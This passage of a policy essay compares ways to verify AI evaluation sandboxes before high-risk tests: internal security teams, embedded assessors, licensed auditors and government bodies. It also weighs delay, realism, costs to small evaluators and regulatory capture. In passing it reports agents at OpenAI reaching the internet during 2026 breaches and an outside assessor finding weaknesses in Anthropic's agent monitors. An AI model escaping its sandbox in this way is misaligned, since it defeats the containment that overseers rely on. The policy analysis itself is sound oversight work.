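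The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the state laws or add to them. As introduced, it would stop states from setting their own requirements for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). That would remove most of SB 53. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, drafted a version that would override only weaker state laws and widen incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January, a member will have to reintroduce it in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers.

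### The laboratory's own security team

If a law did require approval before a test, the laboratory's own security engineers could give it. They know the network best, can inspect a sandbox within hours and need no special permission to see secret models. They are also the cheapest choice, and any other reviewer will depend on them for information.

But they answer to the same managers as the people who want the results, and may share their assumptions. OpenAI's staff knew in May that agents had reached the internet, but the people who could have acted on this did not find out. An internal team that reported to the board instead of the research managers would be more independent. It could still overlook a danger that everyone in the company had grown used to, as NASA's managers did with the damaged rings.

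### An embedded outside assessor

Amodei's plan would require embedded assessors, who usually work at the company's offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Charnock and colleagues describe the first such assessment of an AI developer, which took place in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. This is only one case, but it suggests that a single outsider with good access can find faults that the company's staff have missed.

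The second assessment was the investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. A sandbox reviewer would need that kind of data, so employee-like access has to include the network as well as transcripts and interviews.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments covering monitoring, security controls and permissions, and alignment. Assessors would have the same access as a senior employee doing the same work, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing anything more. The assessors would publish detailed findings at least every quarter. Continuous assessment suits sandboxes especially well because a connection can open between visits.

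Companies worry about their secrets, so the paper suggests vetting assessors, supervising them, limiting what they can take off site, and requiring them to wait before joining a competitor. It argues that on-site work can be safer than remote work because the sensitive material never has to leave the building.

The larger weakness is that an embedded assessor, as the paper describes the role, can't stop a test. Serious concerns go to a senior employee, then to the board, and eventually perhaps to a government. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded assessors, but those promises could lapse, and an assessor who depends on the company's goodwill has a reason to go easy on it. To serve as a check before a test starts, the assessor would need the right to delay it, and the company would need to have no power to dismiss an assessor who used that right.

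### A licensed private verifier

A government can also license private firms to do the checking. California's SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-credentialed auditors, with the criteria for choosing them due by 1 May 2027. A company that passes such an audit can mention it in court if it is later sued, but the audit doesn't settle the case. From 2029, a separate law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. Moses notes that neither law requires developers to be audited.

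Licensing private firms to review experiments could add reviewers faster than a government could hire them. But the company being checked usually chooses and pays the firm, so a firm that often refuses approval may lose customers. The state could reduce this pressure by assigning the firms itself, or by planting faults in sandboxes and withdrawing the licence of any firm that kept missing them.

Outside expertise does not guarantee a careful check either, as the untested connection at Irregular showed. A verifier's contract would need to name the person who must test each connection.

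Illinois's yearly audits will be too infrequent for auditors to approve individual tests, but auditors could still examine whether a laboratory makes its own checks before each test.

### A government body

Only a government can compel a company to admit inspectors or forbid it to run a test. A government also has less to gain from the results than the company does, but it needs enough specialists. Agence Europe reported, before enforcement began, that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The European Commission says that a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office and held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

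Suppose that two specialists need a week to review one sandbox and type of evaluation. Forty specialists in such an office could then complete roughly 1,000 reviews a year if they did nothing else, or 100 if they spent a tenth of their time on reviews. That might be enough for the strict tier of tests at a handful of developers, provided that each approval covers many runs.

Governments also run tests themselves. AISI has as much technical skill as any public body in this field, but it misjudged how much access to give its own agents. It shouldn't approve its own evaluations, just as the department that was a major customer of the institute at Pirbright shouldn't have licensed it.

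On this evidence, an embedded assessor is best placed to judge a sandbox, but only if a government backs the role. The assessor could examine the set-up on site and delay a test. A public agency would choose the assessor, set the minimum checks and settle disputes. The laboratory's own engineers would still do most of the work. Nobody has tried this arrangement, and the two short assessments of 2026 can't show how well it would work with hundreds of tests a year.

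### Time lost to checks and to breaches

The main objection to requiring safety verification before an experiment is that it delays work. Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some of their work for days or weeks after the breaches of 2026.

However, the breaches caused those stoppages, and checks beforehand might have prevented some of them. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses total 25 days. If checks that each delayed work by one day had prevented both, OpenAI could have run 25 of them before losing as much time. A laboratory that started a high-risk evaluation every week would reach that number in about six months. This supports checks that take hours, or that a reviewer can do while engineers are still preparing the test, as the nuclear panel did. A month's wait before every evaluation would be much harder to justify.

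No laboratory seems to have published how much money its pauses cost or how much research came too late because of them. Nor has anyone measured how long an independent review of a sandbox takes, because such reviews are not yet routine.

A rule would also have to settle what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer in time. If silence counts as approval, an understaffed agency will let through experiments it hasn't reviewed, and if silence counts as refusal, it will block them, including tests that would have revealed a danger. As a compromise, the laboratory could begin a safer version while it waits, for example with the network closed and only simulated machines as targets. Reviewers could also review safety tests first.

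### Less realistic tests

A gate would probably lead testers to cut off internet access. Copying tools and saved web pages into the sandbox restores only part of the lost realism, and how much is unknown because no one seems to have published scores for the same model on the same tasks with and without internet access. A laboratory could get a first estimate by giving some agents the saved material and others none. If the material hardly changed the score, live access would probably add little for tasks of that kind. If it raised the score a lot, the testers would have a stronger case for asking the reviewer for a narrow, closely monitored connection.

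### Small and academic evaluators

Reviews have fixed costs, which burden small teams most. In an invented example, a $50,000 review would add 50 per cent to the cost of a $100,000 university project but only 0.5 per cent to that of a $10 million evaluation at a large developer. No survey seems to have measured the real figures. Some university groups might give up hazardous tests, and the public would then depend more on what developers choose to report about themselves.

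Small evaluators fall outside current laws mainly because those laws apply to developers. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This helps universities, but a small firm that tests someone else's powerful model can do as much damage as the developer could. The duty to verify safety should therefore apply to anyone who runs a high-risk experiment.

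Those best able to bear the burden of review can still take it on. A developer that provides a model with reduced safeguards could pay for the review or supply a sandbox that a reviewer has already approved. A university group that used the approved sandbox unchanged would then need only a short check that the network was still closed. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest standard contracts, so that evaluators don't each have to negotiate access from scratch.

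### Whether the regulator would serve the regulated

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. Large developers can afford compliance departments, so a complicated approval process might protect them from new competitors. They also have much of the expertise, so whoever writes the rules will need their help.

People who understand these systems move between AI companies, government and research organizations. Of those who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's guide to SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third California's emergency services office. The EU's Scientific Panel includes Hjalmar Wijk, who took part in the investigation at OpenAI, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the paper on embedded assessments. This is not evidence of improper influence, and a panel without such people would know much less.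 But it means that regulators will often be judging the work of former or future colleagues.

The charge of regulatory capture is less convincing against a rule that requires safety verification only before tests with capable models, powerful tools and reduced safeguards than against a licence to build AI at all. Such a rule would fall mostly on the largest developers and would not affect a new company selling ordinary software. Voluntary schemes are also exposed to capture, perhaps more so, since under the White House Accord the companies write the standards themselves.

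Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each decision, except details that would help an attacker, would make favouritism easier to spot. Requiring reviewers to wait before joining a company they had assessed would also help, but it would make the job less attractive to people with scarce skills. There is no record yet from which to measure how often AI reviewers give way to the companies they check.
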